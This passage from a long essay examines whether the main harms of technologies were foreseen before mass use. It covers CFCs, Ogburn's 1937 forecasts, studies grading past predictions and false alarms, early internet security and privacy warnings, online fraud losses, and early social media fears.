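Governments began to act before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in December 1978, and Canada and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised to stop production if credible evidence of harm appeared, but it set a high standard for that evidence. Production outside the United States was still growing in the early 1980s.

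Countries signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for later agreements, two months before Farman's paper came out. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on CFCs, in September 1987, just before the results of the flights came out. Evidence of ozone losses outside Antarctica came the next March. Statisticians had looked for a decline over the northern hemisphere for 11 years without finding one, because they assumed any decline would be the same all year round. When a new panel looked at each season separately, it found clear losses in winter. Ten days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

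Every country has since ratified the protocol. Ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions of chemicals used to make other products could delay recovery by up to a decade.

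The ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds made it the seventh largest in 48 years, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, quotes an estimate that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

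Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. A 2016 amendment to the protocol limits them, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

CFCs went on sale in the early 1930s, so introduction ended around 1940. Half of American homes had a mechanical refrigerator by the early 1940s, but many still used sulphur dioxide, so 1950 is a reasonable date for mass use of CFCs. Any mass-use date before 1974 gives the same scores. Ozone depletion is the usual choice for the dominant harm, although the Montreal Protocol prevented most of the damage. CFCs also trap heat, as the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out in 1975. A full count might rank warming first, but that would not change the result, because no one had stated either harm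 by 1950.

| Harm | By 1940 | By 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion (dominant harm) | unstated | unstated |
| Warming from CFCs | unstated | unstated |

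## Organised efforts to predict side effects and to check old predictions, from 1937

Mario Molina picked the chlorofluorocarbon question from a list of possible projects, and had he picked another, the warning might have come years later. When he chose it, governments had already been trying for decades to make such discoveries depend less on luck. Other researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true. Their counts cover far more predictions than a few famous technologies can, but most don't measure whether people foresaw the worst harm.

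### Thirteen inventions

In the summer of 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt took a 450,000-word government report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, on a weekend cruise down the Potomac, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The sociologist William Ogburn had directed the research. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) notes that he had run a large study of social trends for President Hoover and had been president of the American Statistical Association.

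Ogburn followed chains of effects. An invention first changes the habits of the people who use it, those habits change something else, and the influence weakens with each step. He enjoyed speculating about how the tin can might have lowered the birth rate, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*.

The report named thirteen inventions for immediate study. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary of the time, lists them all, including television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber, the car trailer and growing crops in trays. The thirteen did not include the electronic computer, the jet engine, the antibiotic or the nuclear reactor, though all four were working within ten years.

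The best forecast concerned the mechanical cotton picker, which inventors had demonstrated but few farmers used. Ogburn asked whether the South's surplus workers would "flood the northern and western cities". He warned that the effect on Black Southerners might be catastrophic and that the region's politics might change greatly. By the end of the 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton, and about five million Black Americans had left the South since 1940. The machine was only one cause of this migration, since many people left for wartime factory jobs before it was common. But the warning was specific enough that a mayor of Chicago or Detroit who believed it could have started building houses.

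Ogburn wasn't alone in this. Around then, Time magazine reported, agriculture secretary Henry Wallace passed on an estimate that an efficient picker might displace more than half a million tenant families. So officials named a diffuse social harm before the technology was in general use, which no one did for power station smoke.

The report was wrong about facsimile newspapers, which a machine in the home would print from a wire or radio signal. Ten years later Ogburn was still unsure whether they would catch on, because ordinary newspapers were a cheap substitute. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reproduces the passage. Facsimile newspapers never caught on, and electronic news eventually reached homes through computers. Some of the report's other forecasts were so hedged that they could hardly be wrong. For example, it said that air conditioning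 "may or may not" affect Southern cities within a generation.

Ogburn thought planners would have plenty of time. For 19 very useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, it took an average of 50 years to get from the first working model or patent to important use: 24 years to practical use, another 14 to commercial success and another 12 to important use. The report recommended a permanent board to watch for new inventions and work out their effects.

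### Congress hires forecasters

In 1972, partly because of the dispute over supersonic aircraft, Congress set up something similar, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 studies of the likely effects of technologies to help Congress decide what to do about them. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed it to save money.

One of its sounder forecasts came in a 1984 paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter judged that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on, and forty years later no country has one. A 1982 study of electronic mail was less accurate. It correctly predicted that the amount of mail delivered by the Postal Service would peak and then fall, but it put the peak within about ten years, and the actual peak came in 2006.

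The office usually gave Congress a set of options rather than a prediction. This was sensible, but it makes the office's record hard to grade, and nobody seems to have tried to grade all of it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Ogburn saw the long gap between invention and wide use as an opportunity. David Collingridge, a British academic, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this gap was less useful than it looked. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018), and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, change gets harder because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and some come to depend on its continued use. Leaded petrol, for example, took over most of the American market within thirteen years.

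The strong version of the claim about early ignorance, that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, is false as a general rule. Collingridge's own example was the car. He thought that in 1908 it was easy to change but its consequences were impossible to predict. He was right about smog, but by then many places had limited the speed of cars for years because they feared crashes.

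The weak version, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, is that not enough is known about a technology early on "to warrant controlling its development". This is easier to defend. The chemist who wrote to the US Public Health Service in 1922 about lead dust on busy streets was right, but he had no measurements, and officials could reasonably say that he hadn't proved anything. However, whether enough is known depends on how much proof people demand, and people who demand too much will keep finding it too early to act until it is too late to do so.

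### Counting the hits

A handful of cases can't show how predictable technology is in general, but some studies have checked many forecasts at once. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

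General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was not related to it at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than people who predicted change. If that is right, an organisation can't get a better list of side effects just by hiring more eminent people to write it.

Effects are harder to predict partly because a forecaster has to be right about the new machine and then right about what it will do to society. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of predicted inventions arrive and that forecasters are right about the effects of half of those. Then about 22% of the predicted effects will happen. People usually draw up risk lists when a technology is already on sale and they only have to predict its effects, so Wise's result probably makes that task look somewhat harder than it is.

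*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares what experts and others had said the telephone would do to people's lives with what it did. Many of its effects opposed each other. For example, the telephone helped people move out to the suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical. An engineer at the telephone company pointed out in 1908 that without telephones, a tall building would need so many lifts for messengers that it would have little room for offices. Pool found that the best forecasters, including Alexander Graham Bell, had thought about what would sell as well as what was technically possible. Bell and the engineer both had a financial interest in the telephone, which may be why they thought harder about its uses than its drawbacks.

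The best-documented exercise graded one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate them. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The four rated most accurate included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the four rated least accurate included digging mines with nuclear explosives and two forecasts of human hibernation.

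Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which Muehlhauser calculates as a probability between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put the main hundred above 83%. It's hard to read "very likely" as anything but a confident prediction, although they said elsewhere in the book that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

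They did much better on computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. A falling price helps predict what people will be able to afford, but it is little help in predicting what they will do with it. The historian Jill Lepore went back to a 1968 book of predictions for 2018 and concluded that most of the expected machines had arrived, but with consequences "wildly different from those anticipated", according to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018). Her conclusion was one reader's impression, with no panel or scoring, but it fits what Wise found.

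These percentages depend heavily on who does the grading. Albright's judges differed greatly on how many of the hundred forecasts had happened. The disagreement is more extreme for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with getting 86% of 147 predictions right. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and put the figure at 7%. Luu is a harsh marker, and the other futurists he could score got 10% or less. Even so, the gap is too large for any single hit rate to be relied on.

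| Study | What it graded | Share that came true | Did it grade harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American forecasts, 1890–1940 | under half | some, among effects of all kinds |
| Pool | forecasts about the telephone | compared topic by topic | some, among effects of all kinds |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 | about 45% | no, inventions only |
| Luu | claims by well-known futurists | mostly 10% or less | no, inventions and trends |

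A more basic problem is that these numbers measure the share of predictions that came true, while the completeness of a risk list depends on the share of harms that somebody predicted. If a panel in 1935 had named ten dangers of refrigerants, all to do with leaks, and all ten had happened, it would have had a perfect score but missed the damage to the ozone layer. The most accurate forecaster in Luu's comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100% mainly by making cautious predictions and betting against rash ones, which adds nothing to a list of dangers.

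### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's two collections of case histories, from 2001 and 2013, start with harms, mostly ones that followed a warning, so they can't be used to estimate how often harms went unforeseen or how often warnings were false alarms. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

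Critics of regulation had meanwhile published whole books of such examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 of them from the literature and from interviews. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have taken measures against the suspected risk, and there must now be "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 collection, list the verdict on every case:

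| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | mobile phones |
| Governments never took measures | 11 | the measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another one | 6 | nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | swine flu |

The 28 real risks include global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which had both appeared in books about environmental scares in the 1990s. The other three false alarms were American officials' expectation that a corn disease would return in 1971, the belief that the sweetener saccharin causes cancer in people, and the fear that irradiated food would harm people who ate it.

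The swine flu alarm of 1976 was false but reasonable. That January, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and every new strain on record had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors noticed that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among everyone else. The government stopped the programme. No swine flu appeared anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no epidemic.

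One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. That would have cost less if the disease never spread, but officials feared that they couldn't distribute the doses fast enough if it did. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate everyone was defensible even in hindsight.

Only four of the 88 cases, or 5%, counted as false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But that figure depends heavily on their definition, which includes only cases where a government acted on the warning. A predicted harm that never occurs is a false alarm whether or not a government acts on it. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism was wrong and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it isn't among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If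 all 11 cases without government measures were false alarms, the total would rise to 15, or 17%. If the 32 undecided cases were also false alarms, it would be 47, or 53%.

The true figure is somewhere in between. One of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections. But some of the undecided cases now look like false alarms. For example, a large review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

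In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) approves of the attempt to count false alarms but argues that the criteria were loose enough to label even a nonexistent risk as real. Regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure in order to be safe, and Cox objects to treating such assumptions as measurements. He also objects to treating statistical associations as causal when nobody had shown that they were. Some of the 28 cases classed as real risks do look doubtful. For example, there is little good evidence that the flavouring monosodium glutamate causes more than mild, passing symptoms. Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases was partly subjective and that other researchers might get different totals, but they stand by the finding that real false alarms were few.

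Cox's criticism weakens the 5% figure without replacing it. But even if every case were sorted correctly, the results would not show how often warnings are false. The 88 cases are warnings that someone objected to enough to criticise in print, and most came from a few books. Such books are unlikely to include predictions that everyone ignored and then forgot. To measure the rate of false alarms, a researcher would have to start with all the warnings from some period, including those that attracted little attention, and follow up each one.

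### Catching up

In a 2024 paper, Clinton Andrews asked what could have helped people foresee harm in four well-known cases: chlorofluorocarbons, drones, the drug thalidomide and Facebook's news feed. He compared several methods, including analogy with older technologies, projection from known science, open discussion and small-scale testing.

Most of the analytical methods failed to predict the harm from thalidomide. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and women took it for morning sickness. Chemists had made it from two compounds that both seemed safe, and animal tests showed none of the damage that it later did to thousands of unborn children. Review procedures kept it from being approved in the United States, where a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer had to examine the applicant's data. None of them was satisfied, including the medical officer, who was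 in her first year in the job. The application was still pending when the applicant withdrew it. The reviewers could block approval by refusing to accept weak evidence of safety, without having to predict birth defects.

For a while, military planners misjudged drones because they compared them to piloted aircraft. They focused on speed and payload, and treated cheap civilian models as a separate subject. But some people asked early on whether inexpensive drones would make it easier to start a war.

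Andrews concludes that society often tries to avoid a technology's harms only after it has been introduced, but before it is widely used. The American wiring code of 1897 fits this well, since it came fifteen years after the Pearl Street station opened and nearly thirty years before half of American homes had electricity. Chlorofluorocarbons don't fit, because the first bans came when the world was already making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. Thalidomide fits in the United States but not in Germany. Andrews chose four famous cases and calls the evidence from them suggestive, so "often" is about the strongest claim it can support.

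He also noticed that testing had not helped anyone anticipate the harm in any of the four, although companies tested their products to improve them. One of his suggestions is to require inventors to write a paragraph about possible unintended consequences whenever they disclose an invention. This would take little effort, and it might have identified the harm from something like the cotton picker, whose effects people could work out by asking who would lose their jobs. It would have helped less with chlorofluorocarbons, because Thomas Midgley, who had thought about safety in 1930, would probably have written about leaks.

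## Computer networks and the internet, from 1967 to 2001

Specialists began warning about computer networks before there was one to use. The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department that opened in 1969 with four sites. Counting from 1969, the introduction period ends at the first cut-off, in 1979, when nearly all users were still researchers or worked for the military. Mass use came around 2001, when half of American households were online. Counting instead from 1989, when a company first sold dial-up internet access to the public, would move the first cut-off to 1999. It would also change the score of the dominant harm, which the alternative dates for electricity and the car would not.

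### The specialists' warnings

Computers in the 1960s were so expensive that many people had to share one, often from a distance over telephone lines. In April 1967, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mostly for the US military, described the risks to a conference. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) assumed that people would try to break in, since the information was worth money. Spies might tap the lines, an operator might replace the protective software with a rigged version, and a clever user might alter the system without anybody noticing. Ware pointed out that permanent passwords, which some universities thought were good enough, were easy to steal. He also expected networks to "inevitably go international", and wondered whether a foreign government would one day attack a commercial network.

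Some remedies were already known. *System Implications of Information Privacy* (Petersen and Turn, 1967), presented at the same conference, discussed one-time passwords, which banks now send to their customers' phones.

Privacy was the other early concern. Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, argued in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) that computers would let governments and companies combine scattered records into a file on each person. Congress had already held hearings on the subject. Ware (1970), in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, called for safeguards before such files became common. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which restricted what federal agencies could do with their files. Break-ins and surveillance were therefore both recognized risks well before 1979.

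In a 1968 article, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had each run the Defense Department office that funded computer research, worried about who would be left out, asking, "Will 'to be on line' be a privilege or a right?" They expected online communities to form around shared interests instead of location, and thought this would make people happier. Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff were similarly hopeful in *The Network Nation* (1978), predicting that Americans would exchange information and companionship with strangers all over the country.

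By the 1990s some specialists saw the same effect as a danger. Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 1996 that a network could split people into narrow groups, because it lets them reach more people but gives them no more time. Suppose someone has time for 20 correspondents, and one person in 100 shares their main interest. A village of 500 has about five such people, so the other 15 correspondents have to be neighbours with different interests. On a network of a million people, all 20 can share the interest. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson added that the outcome depends on what people want, since someone who likes variety can use the same network to find it. The law professor Cass Sunstein applied the argument to politics in *Republic.com* (2001), fearing that people would read only news that suited them, talk to others who did the same, and become more extreme.

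### Why the designers left the network open

The people who ran the ARPANET knew it was insecure. In December 1973 Robert Metcalfe, an engineer who worked on it, warned other users in a memo that many sites had passwords that were easy to guess. Two high-school students in Los Angeles had got hold of the master password to one system.

But the community was small, and a newcomer usually needed an account at a university or a defence contractor. Security was also missing from the list of the internet's original design goals that David Clark, one of its chief architects, published in 1988. The main goal was to connect existing networks, and the next was to keep communication going when parts of the system failed. Tracking who used which resources came last. Encryption was slow, and Ware had noted that civilian users generally couldn't buy good equipment for it.

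Ware had also warned that designers could not count on users' good will. Military users worked under common rules and could lose their jobs for breaking them, but people from many companies would have no shared authority over them. This hardly mattered while the network was tiny. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) traces its growth from four sites in 1969 to 213 in 1981, 10,000 in 1987 and 100,000 in 1989. The armed forces moved to a separate network in 1983 because of security concerns, while everyone else stayed on the open one.

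The designers' choice was not clearly wrong. Anyone could connect a machine or write a new program without permission, which is a large part of why the internet beat its rivals. A locked-down ARPANET might have stayed small, and the public might have joined some other open network with the same problems.

The most complete official study of computer security, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, also reached few of the people who could have used it. Ware chaired the Defense Department committee that wrote it. The government kept it classified for nine years, and RAND republished it only in 1979.

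### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It entered computers through a debugging feature in a common mail program and a flaw in a program that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited machines that were set up to accept logins from each other without a password.

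Morris apparently did not mean to do any damage. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy running, and usually stopped if it did. But an administrator could have faked a running copy to keep the program out, so Morris made one copy in seven stay regardless. That proportion was far too high, and machines filled up with copies and slowed drastically, though the program destroyed no files. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, but this is a rough guess.

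The worm confirmed Ware's warning that one resourceful person could be a serious threat. It also exploited weaknesses that experts had described long before. Morris's father, a government computer security expert, had co-written a 1979 paper that found that 86% of 3,289 sampled passwords were easy to guess.

The Defense Department responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate repairs. Administrators fixed the specific flaws, but nobody rebuilt the network. Rebuilding it by then would have meant changing tens of thousands of machines belonging to organisations with no common authority over them, which is the difficulty Collingridge had described in 1980.

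### Four thousand predictions

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is the largest collection of what people expected from the internet when the public was starting to join. It holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Journalism professor Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates compiled it in 2003. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, the project copied the method of Pool's study of the telephone. The team first listed 200 prominent internet figures, then spent eight months searching books, newspapers and websites for predictions by them or anyone else.

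The share of these predictions that concerned harms is unknown. Elon University sorts them under headings such as "Privacy/Surveillance" and "Crime/Fraud/Terrorism", but gives no totals, and a prediction about privacy could be hopeful or gloomy. The sample is also skewed towards people journalists wanted to quote. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions.

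In an earlier Elon study, Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions, mostly from 1993 to 1995, from sources including *The New York Times* and the technology magazine *Wired*. Their appendix lists two predictions under privacy, five under security and four under spam, which together make up 4.5% of the total. Worries also appear under other headings, such as a widening gap between rich and poor, so the full share of worries is higher. But Book and Frontani remark that people predicted little about security or privacy.

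None of those eleven predictions describes a stranger cheating someone out of their savings. Negroponte foresaw "a new kind of fraud", but he meant forwarding copyrighted articles to thousands of people. The lawyer Stewart Baker made a better prediction about privacy in 1994, when he expected the biggest threat to come from what people chose to reveal. The novelist Michael Crichton looked forward to software that would assemble a front page of stories that interested him, which is close to what Sunstein later feared.

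### What the public was afraid of

The public worried much more than these forecasters did, and its biggest fear was pornography. In July 1995 *Time* ran a cover story on "cyberporn", based on a student's study that found that 83.5% of the pictures in certain online discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon pointed out that these groups were a tiny part of the internet. Congress still banned indecent material that children could see online, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1997.

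By 2001 child sexual abuse images had become the main concern about online crime. Pew Research Center's *Fear of Online Crime* (2001) reports that 92% of Americans were worried about them, and half called them the most heinous crime online. Credit card theft worried 87%, wide-scale fraud 80% and hackers in government networks 78%. Fear of online card fraud was far more common than experience of it. In Ipsos' *Online Security Concerns Have Chilling Effect on Consumers* (2001), a survey of 8,500 adults in 16 countries, 46% called it a major concern, but only 1% said it had happened to them.

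People also feared that the internet would make them lonely. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues published a study of 73 Pittsburgh families in their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers followed up some of the same people, most of these effects had disappeared. NSF's *New Report Challenges Assumptions About What the Internet Means to the Public* similarly reported that a 2000 national survey by the University of California, Los Angeles, found Americans using the internet a great deal without giving up their social lives. The fear of isolation seems to have been mistaken for the internet of the 1990s, though these findings don't show how social media later affected teenagers.

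### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Robert Bemer had warned about this in 1971. In the late 1990s companies and governments checked and repaired their systems, which is usually estimated to have cost around $300 billion worldwide. Some commentators predicted long blackouts and food shortages.

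Very little went wrong. One of the more serious errors was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them incorrect estimates of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome.

Either the repairs worked or little had needed repair. Countries such as Italy and Russia started repairs late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but had few problems. The economist John Quiggin has argued from such comparisons that much of the money was wasted. However, the countries that spent less may have relied less on old custom software, and they could use commercial programs that American companies had already fixed.

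The Y2K bug was a real danger, and repairs probably prevented many errors in billing, pensions and medical records. The warnings of blackouts and food shortages were probably a false alarm, because neither happened even in countries that had done little to prevent them. Nobody can say confidently how much of the $300 billion was spent on the real danger and how much on the false alarm, because engineers seldom left an identical system unrepaired for comparison.

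### Where the money goes now

The FBI opened a centre for complaints about internet fraud in 2000. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows reported losses rising from $17.8 million in 2001 to $20.9 billion in 2025, more than a thousandfold. Part of the rise must come from more people knowing where to complain. Fraud made up 85% of the 2025 losses. These are some of the main categories, along with two that people often worry about:

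| Crime | Reported loss, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion |
| Personal data breaches | $1.31 billion |
| Romance scams | $0.93 billion |
| Impersonating the government | $0.80 billion |
| Credit card and cheque fraud | $0.28 billion |
| Ransomware | $0.03 billion |

Most of the investment losses came from cryptocurrency scams. A stranger contacts the victim by text message or on a dating app and eventually recommends a fake trading site. The site shows large profits, and when the victim tries to withdraw them, the scammers demand "taxes" and fees. Gangs in Southeast Asia run many of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour.

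Better computer security would not have stopped most of these losses. Break-ins account for about $5.3 billion, or a quarter of reported losses, if they include data breaches, identity theft, card fraud, malicious software and all business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email account and redirect its payments. Readers who believed Ware in 1967 could have prevented much of that quarter. Most of the other victims sent the money themselves. Card theft, which worried 87% of Americans in 2001, now makes up just over 1% of reported losses, although banks cover much of it, so those customers have less reason to report it to the FBI.

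True losses are much higher because many victims never report. The Consumer Federation of America estimates them at $148 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It appears to have multiplied the FBI's figures by about seven, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of that multiplier. Worldwide figures are even less certain. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, put losses to scams of all kinds at over $1 trillion in its 2024 report and $442 billion in its 2025 report.

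The FBI's figure for losses from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, is far too low. The FBI notes that the figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and that some victims report no loss at all. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $814 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals also killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

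### Choosing the dominant harm

Those deaths are too few to settle the ranking, so the ranking depends on money lost or people affected. Fraud is clearly the largest harm in money lost. Online sexual abuse of children and surveillance are the other candidates if we count people affected. Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, estimated in 2024 that more than 300 million children a year experience online sexual exploitation or abuse. Its definition is broad and includes unwanted sexual messages, but the worst cases do far more damage than losing money. Surveillance reaches almost everyone online, as the documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 made clear. Most of these people suffer no identifiable injury, but some governments use the records to decide whom to arrest.

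Fraud best fits the definition because its losses are large and at least roughly measurable. The choice of harm matters only for 1979, when surveillance was the only one of the three on the risk list. By 2001, all three were on it.

People had written about computer fraud by then. Donn Parker's *Crime by Computer* (1976) collected many cases, often of employees who altered their company's records. But a reader who took the book seriously would have watched bank staff more closely, which doesn't protect a pensioner who sends money to a fake trading site. No description from before 1979 of strangers using a network to cheat the public on a large scale has been found. Such fraud would have been hard to predict, since the ARPANET was closed to the public and nobody could send money over it. Still, swindlers had long used the post and the telephone, so anyone who expected the public to join the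 network could have guessed that swindlers would join too.

If the introduction is dated from 1989 instead, fraud is scored as "listed" at both dates. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set up an office in 1998 to deal with internet fraud.

Ransomware had a more precise early warning than fraud did. In 1989 someone mailed out thousands of floppy disks containing a program that hid the recipients' files and displayed a demand for payment to an address in Panama. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung explained how a virus could use strong encryption to make such extortion work. Few people outside their field noticed, and ransomware was not among the main public worries in 2001.

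| Harm | By 1979 | By 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud (dominant harm) | unstated | listed |
| Break-ins and theft of data | listed | listed |
| Ransomware | unstated | stated but unlisted |
| Child sexual abuse material online | unstated | listed |
| Mass surveillance | listed | listed |
| Unequal access | stated but unlisted | listed |
| Splintering into like-minded groups | stated but unlisted | listed |

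## Social media, from 2003 to 2026

When the first big social networks opened, officials already had a list of online dangers and mostly applied it to the new sites. Friendster and MySpace opened to the public in 2003, and Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004. The introduction period, counted from 2003, ended in 2013. The mass-use cut-off came earlier, in 2011, when half of American adults used a social network.

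### Predators, bullies and employers

The biggest early fear was that strangers would use the sites to find children. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made most schools and libraries block social networks, but the Senate never passed it. A month earlier, *The New York Times* had warned job seekers that employers were looking up their profiles. In Missouri, an adult helped to invent a boy who befriended a 13-year-old neighbour, Megan Meier, on MySpace. Megan killed herself in October 2006 after the boy turned against her.

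A group of 50 attorneys general then asked for a study of how technology could protect children, which led to the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008). The task force's members included Facebook, MySpace and Google. A board of academics reviewed the research and found that bullying and harassment, mostly by other children, were the most frequent threats. Criminal cases of sexual exploitation typically involved teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. A child's family and state of mind predicted risk better than the technology the child used.

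Some attorneys general thought this played down the danger from predators, and later events partly support their view. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American investigators linked at least 20 suicides to criminals who had tricked minors into sending sexual pictures and then demanded money.

The task force's summary covers sexual solicitation, harassment, bullying and harmful content. It does not mention compulsive use, political manipulation or the possibility that ordinary use makes children unhappy. The task force asked companies to give researchers anonymised data, which would have helped settle many of the later arguments. Sixteen years later, Andrews found that social media companies constantly ran experiments on their users but rarely shared the results.

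### 700,000 people against the News Feed

On 5 September 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which gathered everything a user's friends did on the site into one running list. Until then, people had to visit each friend's page to see what had changed. Schneier (2006), in *Lessons From the Facebook Riots*, reported that one group protesting the feed gained more than 700,000 members. The feed helped the protest spread by showing people when their friends joined.

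The protesters were worried about privacy. The researcher danah boyd pointed out in *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (2008) that the protesters' friends could already see all this information with some effort, and argued that the feeling of exposure was what upset them. Facebook added privacy settings, and the protest died down.

The believing-reader test is hard to apply to the protest against Facebook's feed. Many protesters wanted Facebook to scrap the feed, which would have removed much of what critics now blame for compulsive use and the spread of false stories. But that benefit would have been accidental, because the protesters' complaint was that too many people could see their news. The privacy settings dealt with that complaint and left the feed in place. The protest therefore adds only loss of privacy to the risk list.

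### Who warned about addiction, mood and politics?

Other people had raised most of the later complaints by 2013. In 2008 the psychiatrist Jerald Block wrote in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that South Korea considered internet addiction one of its most serious public health problems. Officials there were mainly worried about computer games, but a parent who acted on the warning would have limited time on social networks too.

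In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for children's doctors, warned of "Facebook depression" among teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media sites. Its evidence was thin, and a study of 190 university students published soon afterwards found no link between time on Facebook and depression. The warning still meets the rule, which requires only that someone with a duty to look for trouble had named the harm.

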